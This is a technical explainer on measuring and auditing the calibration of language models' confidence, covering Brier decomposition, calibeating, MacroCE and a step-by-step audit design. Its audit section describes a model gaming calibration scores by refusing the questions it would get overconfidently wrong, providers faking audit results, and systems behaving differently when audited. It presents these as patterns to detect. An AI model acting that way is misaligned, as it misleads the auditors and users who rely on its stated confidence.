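Brier score = calibration error + outcome variance − resolution

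The split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. The ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE meet this condition. They have a calibration error of 0.026, an outcome variance of 0.24 and a resolution of 0.09, so their Brier score is 0.026 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.176.

Papers define "sharpness" in different ways. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026) follows a convention in which "sharpness" means the variance within bins and "refinement" means the variance of the forecasts. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) notes that resolution is also called sharpness. For a calibrated model, resolution equals the average squared distance of confidence from the base rate, because confidence and accuracy are the same in every bin, but the two can differ greatly when a model is miscalibrated.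 The zero-or-one model has a sharpness of 0.26 by that distance measure but a resolution of only 0.04, because it sorts the questions exactly as the mixing model does.

### The Brier score and the group test

The outcome variance is 0.24 for every model in the running example, because they all give the same answers. The last column of the table gives the multicalibration error with trivia and medicine as the groups.

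| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Multicalibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Mixing | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Topic-average | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Zero-or-one | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The topic-average model passes the group test but has a worse Brier score than the mixing model, which fails the test, so neither requirement implies the other. Each model's Brier score is the informed model's 0.19 plus the average squared distance between the model's stated probability and the true chance. That addition is 0.1² = 0.01 for the mixing model and 0.2² = 0.04 for the topic-average model, giving scores of 0.20 and 0.23.

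Which model is safer depends on the user. On medicine alone, the mixing model still has the better Brier score (0.22 against 0.25). But the clinic's staff act on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.75, so the topic-average model is safer for the clinic. It never reports that much confidence on a medicine question, while the mixing model sometimes does.

On the whole test, every strictly proper score puts the four calibrated models in the same order. Bröcker extends the split to all such scores and uses DeGroot and Fienberg's ordering of forecasters. If adding randomness to forecaster A's forecasts can reproduce forecaster B's record, then B has no more resolution than A under any of these scores. Here, the mixing model's forecasts can be randomized to reproduce the topic-average model's record. Each 0.8 becomes 0.7 with probability 3/4 and 0.5 with probability 1/4, and each 0.4 becomes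 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.7 with probability 1/4. The resulting 0.7s are right 70% of the time and the 0.5s are right half the time.

### What an overclaim costs

The mixing model's confidence is 0.1 too high on every medicine question, but this adds only 0.01 to its Brier score on medicine because squaring shrinks the error. An error of 0.1 can still matter a great deal to a clinic.

It also makes the error slow to detect. Suppose the mixing and informed models answer the same questions. If q is the true chance and y the outcome, the difference between their penalties on a medicine question is

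(q + 0.1 − y)² − (q − y)² = 0.01 + 0.2(q − y)

The difference on a trivia question is 0.01 − 0.2(q − y). Both average 0.01, with a variance of 0.04 × q(1 − q), which comes to 0.0076 over the four kinds of question. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0076 / 0.01² ≈ 600

If the two models answered different questions, each would need about 5,500, because chance differences between the questions would no longer cancel. The group test needs fewer questions to detect this particular error. About 165 medicine questions are enough to show that mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1, and the evaluator doesn't need an informed model for comparison.

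### Expertise and calibeating

Foster and Hart argue that a test of expertise should use the Brier score rather than calibration alone. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated by adjusting forecasts to the record, but can't get a low Brier score that way. If every day has an independent 50% chance of rain, refinement stays near 0.25 whatever anyone forecasts. It can fall only if the weather has a pattern and the forecaster recognises it. Suppose rain very often comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who notices the first wet day after a dry one can put the next day in a bin where it rains 90% of the time and the variance is only 0.09.

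They describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Expertise lies in the sorting. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days sorts perfectly but labels badly, with a refinement of zero and a calibration error of 1/16.

Once the record is complete, anyone can correct the labels by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain in its bin. This lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration error. Foster and Hart's procedure does nearly as well while the forecasts are still coming in. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the example, the odd days get 100% and the even days 0% from the third day on. Foster and Hart call the procedure "calibeating" because it beats the original forecaster by that forecaster's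 calibration error.

The guarantee holds for any weather. It rests on an identity for the n outcomes in a bin:

sum of (outcome − final average)² = sum of (1 − 1/i) × (outcome i − average of the earlier outcomes)²

Refinement is calculated from the left side. The procedure's Brier score adds the terms on the right without the factor (1 − 1/i), so its total is larger by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≤ ln n + 1. With k possible forecasts and t days, the new Brier score therefore exceeds the original refinement by at most k(ln t + 1)/t. For a forecaster who uses multiples of 10%, this bound is 0.011 after 10,000 days.

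Calibeating preserves expertise but can't create it, so applying it to the constant model leaves one bin and a Brier score of about 0.24. The new forecasts may not be calibrated, though Foster and Hart give a more complicated, randomised procedure whose forecasts are.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is as hard as the standard machine learning problem of doing nearly as well as the best fixed forecast. A developer can calibeat a forecaster by taking any algorithm for that problem and running a separate copy for each value the forecaster uses. With several forecasters to beat, the extra total penalty under the Brier score grows only with the logarithm of their number.

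### When proper scores disagree

In 2026, Foster and Hart asked whether these guarantees hold for proper scores other than the Brier score. They do for calibration: if the squared calibration error shrinks to zero, so does the calibration error under every bounded proper score. But calibeating under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating under other proper scores, because refinement can improve under one score and get worse under another.

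Their example has ten days, five of them wet. A steady forecaster says 20% on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the other five, four of which are wet. A selective forecaster says 50% on six days, three of them wet, 100% on two wet days and 0% on two dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated. The spherical penalty in the table is 1 − r/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of rain and r is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

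| Forecaster | Brier score | Spherical penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.16 | 0.1754 |
| Selective | 0.15 | 0.1757 |

The selective forecaster calibeats the steady one under the Brier score and loses narrowly under the spherical score. Neither can imitate the other by adding randomness, so Bröcker's result doesn't determine which one ranks higher. Users would also disagree about which is more useful. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes two mistakes in ten days with the steady forecaster and at least three with the selective one. But someone who acts only when at least 90% sure gets no use from the steady forecaster.

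Foster and Hart prove that the running-average procedure also works for every proper score whose penalty changes gradually with the forecast, including the spherical score. The counterexample concerns forecasts that happen to meet the definition of calibeating for the Brier score, which need not come from this procedure.

### Accuracy as a confounder

A comparison of Brier scores can reward a model for being right more often when its confidence is no better. Yang and colleagues show this for a model that reports the same confidence q every time and has accuracy a:

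Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

With q = 0.9, the score is 0.33 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, although both models say 0.9 to everything.

A common adjustment is the Brier skill score, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes:

skill = 1 − Brier score / outcome variance = (resolution − calibration error) / outcome variance

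The model with 90% accuracy now gets a skill of zero, since its confidence carries no information, and the one with 60% accuracy gets −0.375. The informed model has a skill of 0.21, the mixing model 0.17, the topic-average model 0.04 and the constant model zero. But skill still depends on how varied the questions are. On a test of easy trivia alone, even the informed model would have a skill of zero, because it would correctly report a confidence of 0.9 every time.

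Yang and colleagues try to remove the influence of accuracy in three ways. They keep only the questions that two models both got right or both got wrong. They reweight the more accurate model's answers, giving wrong ones more weight and right ones less, until its accuracy matches the other model's. They also have both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. The original ECE ranking held under all three adjustments in only 28% of 120 comparisons. In one setting, which compared models with and without extended reasoning, 65% of the rankings reversed.

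These reversals show that raw rankings are fragile, but they don't show that the adjusted rankings are right. Reweighting depends on the outcomes, so it can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If we reweight the informed model's answers to an accuracy of 0.4, its answers with confidence 0.7 appear to be right only 51% of the time, and its ECE rises from zero to 0.16. Yang and colleagues recommend this reweighting as the default, which seems risky for judging whether a model is calibrated.

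Having both models rate the same pool of answers is sounder, because they are then scored on the same outcomes and nobody selects items based on those outcomes. However, this tests how well a model judges answers it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own while answering. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may favour the answer it wrote. Someone who only has to choose a model may not need to remove the effect of accuracy at all, since correct answers are part of what they want.

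### Thresholds and honest hedging

No fixed Brier score identifies a good model, because the best possible score depends on the test. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests instead that a useful forecast should score below the outcome variance, which requires its resolution to exceed its calibration error. This standard excludes the constant model, whose score equals the outcome variance, and the zero-or-one model. It is easy to meet, though, and the topic-average model does so by 0.01.

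A stronger objection to requiring sharpness is that a model that knows little should hedge. On a test of only hard trivia, even the informed model would report 0.5 every time, so it would be indistinguishable from a model that always reports 0.5. If a regulator required confidence to vary by some minimum amount, this honest model would have to exaggerate to pass. A proper score doesn't reward exaggeration, because a model that believes it has a 0.5 chance of being right minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.5.

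Vieira rearranges the Brier score so that one term penalises any difference between the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes. A perfect score of zero requires the two spreads to match and the forecasts to correlate perfectly with the outcomes. Matching the spreads is a poor goal for a forecaster with limited knowledge. The zero-or-one model's confidences have a standard deviation of 0.50, almost the same as the 0.49 of the outcomes, but it has the worst Brier score of the five.

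Low resolution therefore means that users get little information from a model's confidence. To determine whether the model had more information to give, an evaluator needs another forecaster that scores better on the same questions.

### Ranking measures

AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, depends only on the order of the confidences. The order is enough for some purposes. Si and colleagues note that a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low can work well whatever the confidence values are, as long as correct answers get higher values than wrong ones.

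AUROC also can't detect miscalibration. The mixing model would have the same AUROC if it reported 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.8 and 0.4. AUROC does detect the constant model, and in the running example it is especially useful when an evaluator calculates it within each topic.

| Model | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mixing | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
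| Topic-average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The topic-average model scores 0.60 only because it assigns higher confidence to trivia, which is easier than medicine. Within either topic, it does no better than guessing, yet it passes the group test. The mixing model fails the group test but ranks answers within each topic as well as the informed model does, so the two checks complement each other.

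### MacroCE

Si and colleagues designed MacroCE to expose uninformative confidence. It averages the distance between confidence and outcome, giving correct and wrong answers equal total weight. On their main dataset, giving every answer the same confidence produced an ECE of 0.02 but a MacroCE of 0.50. Their method, ConsCal, assigns an answer a confidence of 1 if enough of five versions of the model saved at different stages of training agree on it, and 0 otherwise. It had the best MacroCE, 0.317, although its ECE was 0.33.

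A small human study supported this ranking. Twenty people, five in each of four conditions, judged whether 100 answers were correct. Their F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 0.46 without any confidence shown, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal, although ECE had ranked temperature scaling far ahead.

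*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) later used MacroCE alongside ECE. Its example has two answers, a wrong one with confidence 1 and a right one with confidence 0. If both are in the same bin, ECE is 0 and MacroCE is 1, the worst possible value. The contrast is somewhat artificial, because only a bin covering the whole range from 0 to 1 could hold both.

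MacroCE isn't a proper score. On a large test with base rate b, an answer with true chance q and reported confidence r contributes an amount proportional to

q(1 − r)/b + (1 − q)r/(1 − b)

This is linear in r, so the best report is 1 if q is above the base rate and 0 if q is below it. In the running example, the zero-or-one model follows this rule.

| Model | MacroCE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
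| Zero-or-one | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Informed | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Mixing | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Topic-average | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.24 |

MacroCE ranks the four calibrated models correctly, but it gives the zero-or-one model a better score than any of them. Si and colleagues chose unsquared distances because they thought middling confidence did little to help someone decide whether to trust an answer, though they acknowledge that some applications need it.

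Squaring the distances wouldn't make the measure proper, because giving correct and wrong answers equal total weight also distorts the incentive unless exactly half of the answers are correct. If 60% of the answers are correct, a model that is 70% sure of an answer would get its best expected score by reporting about 61%.

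## How to audit a calibration claim

An audit can detect most of the mixing described so far with a few thousand questions, as long as the developer can't tailor the model's confidence to them. The order of the steps matters because an auditor who chooses the confidence method or the groups after seeing the results can produce a good or bad score by that choice alone.

### Step 1: Draw the questions, seal them and count refusals

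The auditor should draw questions from the use for which the developer claims calibration, because the ECE changes with the mix of easy and hard questions. The auditor should also put new questions to the model instead of relying on the developer's records. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proves that a predictor may need to be far more complex to pass tests that can query it freely than to pass tests of its past predictions, and concludes that auditors should be able to query it freely.

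A developer who knows the questions can easily fake a result. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) calculates how easily for fairness audits, which compare how often two groups get a favourable decision. With 400 known cases split evenly between the groups, changing two decisions hides a disparity of one percentage point. Confidence is at least as easy to fake, since a developer can change it without changing any answers. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the results.

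Their remedy is to make the provider answer a much larger set of candidate questions. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides the selection from the provider. By their formula, changing 220 decisions among 2,000 candidates is enough to pass an audit of 400 with 95% probability. The formula is conservative, so a clever provider might need fewer changes. The auditor also plants "canaries", questions whose usual outputs it already knows, for instance from the public version of the product. If the provider fails to recognise 80% of canaries, five canaries expose the manipulation 2% of the time when it changes two decisions in 400, but about 37% of the time when it changes 220 in 2,000.

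An auditor of a language model can get some of this protection by sending the questions one at a time through ordinary user accounts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that manipulation is easier when the provider sees every query before answering any.

If the audit drops every "I don't know", a model can also improve its score by refusing the questions on which it would be overconfident. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for a best guess after each refusal. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 53% to 22%, but it answered only 29% of the questions. The forced guesses showed that it had withheld 88% of its wrong answers and also 53% of its right ones.

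Refusals also depend on the form of the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models refused 34.5% of true-or-false questions and at most 7.4% of four-option questions under the same conditions. Without the "unknown" option, the models correctly answered between 52.5% and 83.4% of the true-or-false questions they had refused, where guessing would give 50%. The audit should use the question formats that users use, and report ECE for the answered questions and for all questions. If ECE is much lower for the answered questions, refusals are making the model look better calibrated than it is.

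### Step 2: Fix how to obtain the confidence

The auditor can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, convert hedging words such as "probably" into numbers, or measure how often repeated answers agree. These methods can give very different results for the same model. It is usually best to measure confidence in the form users will see.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compared models' stated confidence with how often their repeated answers agreed. They had five commercial models answer each question 50 times and used GPT-5.4, one of the five, to group answers with the same meaning. They picked the most common answer in one half of the responses and used its share of the other half as the agreement-based confidence. Using the same half for both would exaggerate agreement, because the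 most common answer in a sample is often overrepresented there by chance. These are their results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 |

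Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated of the five by stated confidence, but only third by agreement. Its most common answer made up about 84% of its responses on average, so it often repeated the same wrong answer, and you can't detect that from agreement. Across three sets of questions, agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of 15 comparisons. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues treated any response without a readable percentage as 100% confident.

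A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models how confident they were in a fixed answer, using seven prompts that differed in the scale or in the word for confidence. Of the five ways of measuring confidence it tested, stated confidence was the most sensitive to such changes. GPT-4o's confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the prompt. An auditor should fix the exact prompt in advance, then repeat part of the test with other wordings. If the ECE changes by more than chance would explain, the developer's claim holds only for the original prompt.

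Converting words into numbers adds error. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was 7 points, compared with 14 points when GPT-5 did the conversion. Either error could hide a calibration gap of 3 points. The researchers also left refusals out of the ECE but counted them as zero confidence in the AUROC, so the two scores describe different sets of answers.

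An auditor can instead use published figures to convert expressions of confidence into probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But people disagree about what such words mean, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence rather than one number. Scoring the answers with values from both ends of each distribution would show whether the verdict depends on the conversion.

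### Step 3: Ask some questions several times

Repetition exposes confidence that changes at random, as Bob's ranges for his patients did. It also reduces noise, but new questions reduce it more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a measured average over n questions, each asked K times, into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

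In the running example, the variance between questions is 0.05 and the variance within a question is 0.19, if every repeat is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. Asking 5,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for asking 1,000 questions five times each, which takes the same number of answers. It makes sense to ask most questions once and repeat a random few hundred.

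Repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence, and neither are answers to several questions about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles this by resampling whole clusters of related answers.

### Step 4: Score two simple baselines

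The auditor next scores the constant model and the topic-average model on the same questions. The auditor should calculate the base rate and topic averages from one half of the questions, score the baselines on the other half, and then swap the halves, so that no baseline is scored on the outcomes used to build it. With 250 answers per topic, errors in the averages add at most 0.001 to the baseline's Brier score.

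If a model's Brier score is no better than the constant model's, its confidence helps users no more than its overall accuracy would. If the model beats the constant model but not the topic-average model, the developer could replace its confidence with a short table of accuracy by topic. Comparing the Brier penalties question by question is best, because differences in difficulty then cancel.

### Step 5: Publish some groups and keep others secret

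If developers know every group on the list, they can fit their model's confidence to those groups. In the running example, a developer who knew the topics could use the topic-average model, which would pass the check by topic but fail the check by difficulty. A developer who knew the difficulty levels could use the mixing model, which would do the reverse. Publishing some of the groups is still useful, since honest developers can use them to find what to fix.

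Auditors should choose secret groups that a user could recognise before knowing the answer, such as groups based on language, question format or difficulty as rated by another model. To show that they didn't pick the groups after seeing the results, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the list beforehand and reveal the list afterwards. They should replace secret groups after reporting on them.

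Small groups need the most protection. In the fairness setting, Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of decisions a provider must change is proportional to the size of the smaller group. In their data on hateful posts, one group made up only 8% of the cases, and the chance of catching a manipulation stayed very small even with 50 canaries. The auditor can draw extra questions for such groups and weight them back down in the overall score.

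### Step 6: Run the cheap tests first

1. Look at the confidences without the answer key. Very few distinct values suggest something close to a constant model, and empty or huge prediction sets are visible immediately.
2. Compare mean confidence with accuracy, and the Brier score with the two baselines.
3. Estimate the overall calibration error.
4. Compare mean confidence with accuracy in each group, published and secret.
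5. Check each level of confidence within each group, or train a classifier to predict the model's errors, as in the tests of conditional coverage.

A model that fails an early test may not need the later ones, which take far more data.

For the third test, the binned ECE tends to be too high, but Berta and colleagues offer an estimate that, on average, is never above the true error. It works like the absolute ERT from the tests of conditional coverage, except that each answer's stated confidence replaces the coverage target, and a curve that predicts accuracy from stated confidence replaces the classifier. The method also measures overconfidence and underconfidence separately, using the answers for which the curve lies below the stated confidence to measure overconfidence and the others to measure underconfidence.

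*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no estimate of ECE is reliable for a model that almost never states the same confidence twice. The auditor sees one outcome for each confidence value, and the true accuracy could jump between 0 and 1 from one value to the next. Asking for confidence in multiples of 10% avoids this problem.

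### Step 7: Simulate the thresholds

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, so the auditor needs to know how large an ECE to expect from chance alone. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a simple way to estimate this.

1. Keep the model's stated confidences as they are.
2. For each answer, draw a pretend outcome that is "correct" with a probability equal to the stated confidence.
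3. Calculate the ECE from the pretend outcomes.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated ECE is higher than the real one.

The p-value is the share of simulated errors larger than the measured one. In the survey's example, the measured error was 0.18, and only about 1.6% of the simulated errors were larger, so the model was probably miscalibrated. The method works for any score, including the gap in a group. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses such simulations to draw a band on a reliability diagram, showing how far a calibrated model's curve could stray from the diagonal by chance.

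The simulated outcomes are independent, so the thresholds will be too low if the real questions come in clusters. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) also reports that a related resampling method raised too many false alarms when there were many possible answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives a rank-based test of perfect calibration that is valid for finite samples.

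Checking many groups requires a correction, because each check can raise a false alarm. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of ten with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, flagging groups until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method only limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Suppose three groups have p-values of 0.002, 0.008 and 0.04, and the other seven have p-values above 0.2. Holm's method flags only the first group, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first two. Holm's method suits a public accusation because it is stricter, while Benjamini–Hochberg is fine for deciding where to collect more data. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison made, including those a user might want to leave out of the report.

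### An audit with 5,000 questions

Suppose the auditor has 5,000 independent questions, asks each one once and divides them into ten groups of 500. Splitting each group by ten levels of confidence gives 100 cells, with 50 answers in each if the answers are spread evenly. The table gives the smallest gap between mean confidence and accuracy that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the same formula that gave 196 answers for a gap of 10 points.

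| Where the gap is | Answers | One check | Corrected for all checks at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| One of ten groups | 500 | 6.3 points | 8.2 points |
| One of 100 cells | 50 | 20 points | 31 points |

The audit is therefore precise overall, adequate for groups and poor for single cells. If the questions were as closely related as those in DROP, all the figures could be three times as large.

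The simulated thresholds for ECE follow the same pattern. With ten equally full bins and typical confidences, a perfectly calibrated model's overall ECE would average about 0.016 and exceed 0.022 only 5% of the time. In a group of 500, the average would be 0.05. An auditor who checks ten groups of this size shouldn't fail any group whose ECE is below about 0.08.

Suppose five of the groups are trivia subjects and five are medical specialties, each with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The mixing model would pass the overall test, but its confidence is 10 points off in every group, and the corrected check would flag each group at least 98% of the time. The topic-average model would have no gap in any group, but it would tie with the topic-average baseline, and a secret split by difficulty would show a 20-point gap on the 2,500 easy questions.

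An auditor can detect very large calibration errors from only a few answers. If a model states 90% confidence in its answers about one drug and is always wrong, four answers are enough, because a calibrated model would get all four wrong only once in 10,000 times. However, the auditor will only detect this error if that drug is on the list of topics to test.

A pass means little unless the audit could have detected a gap that matters. If a clinic can tolerate errors of up to 5 percentage points in each specialty, 500 questions per specialty are too few. The audit would need about 780 per specialty for a single check, or about 1,330 with the correction for ten checks.

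### What the failures suggest

| Pattern | What it suggests | How it can arise innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Low ECE, but no gain over the constant baseline | The developer replaced or flattened the confidences | The model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or ordinary recalibration flattened its confidence |
| Low ECE, with opposite gaps in two groups | Overconfident answers in one group offset underconfident ones in the other | Confidence follows difficulty too weakly, as in the hard-easy effect |
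| Published groups pass, secret groups fail | The developer fitted the confidence to the list | The developer corrected the known gaps in good faith |
| Low ECE on answered questions, much higher on all | Refusals remove the overconfident cases | The model refuses sensibly, and its forced guesses are unlike its normal answers |
| Correct coverage, with many empty or huge sets | The method mixes useless sets with very wide ones | The model is more accurate than the target requires, or some inputs really are very uncertain |

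None of these patterns shows intent, but in every case the model's stated confidence is less useful to users than the headline score implies. Canaries, which are questions asked with the same prompt and settings in both a declared audit and the public product, provide better evidence of intent. If the model's confidence differs systematically between the two, something in the system handles the audit differently.

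### Why an audit can't verify a single answer's probability

Suppose an auditor draws 100 questions at random, and a model gives 90% confidence to its answer to each. Each answer might have a 90% chance of being right. Or the model might always get the same 90% of the questions that could have come up right and the rest wrong. The number of correct answers in the sample follows the same distribution in both cases, so no test based on the outcomes alone can tell them apart. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) makes this argument about predictions that a prisoner will reoffend, and concludes that observing one outcome per person gives no information about how risk varies between people, however many people there are.

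Group checks partly solve this problem by using other information about the questions. If the wrong answers in the second world are all in Spanish, a check by language finds them. *On Individual Risk* (2014) argues that an individual's risk makes sense only relative to a specified body of information. An auditor can therefore say that 90% confidence is wrong given a question's language and topic, but can't give the one true probability for that question.

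Repeated sampling measures how often a model answers a question correctly, which is different from how likely a given answer is to be correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. They estimated how often the model was correct from 100 responses per question, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Doing this for all 5,000 questions in the audit would take half a million responses.

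Suppose a model dates a painting to 1642 in 60 of 100 attempts and to 1646 in the other 40, and 1642 is right. A confidence of 60% correctly describes how often the model succeeds. But a user sees only one answer, which is either 1642 and certainly right or 1646 and certainly wrong. If the model instead gives the same answer every time, its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and we can't expect an honest model that isn't sure to report either number.

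Xia and colleagues simulated a method that used only a question's known difficulty to set its confidence, so every answer to that question got the same confidence, right or wrong. The method had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such confidence is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it can't help choose between two conflicting answers to the same question.

Some benchmarks, such as *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), score each question separately. *GRACE* has 243 quiz questions whose clues become gradually easier, and it compares models with teams of human players. Before an adjustment for human performance, a question's score averages the model's confidence over the clues, counting it as positive when the model's guess is right and negative when it is wrong. This can identify questions on which a model is confidently wrong. But like MacroCE, the score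 rewards exaggeration, because a model does best by reporting a confidence of 1 whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. The score therefore combines accuracy and boldness, and doesn't test whether the stated probability is right.

Dwork and colleagues propose a standard that an audit can apply. A model passes if no test on a chosen list can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the model's confidences, as in step 7. For tests that use only the questions, predictions and outcomes, they prove that passing is essentially the same as multicalibration on a matching list of groups. A pass means that the confidences fit the evidence as far as those tests can determine, but a longer list could still find a fault.
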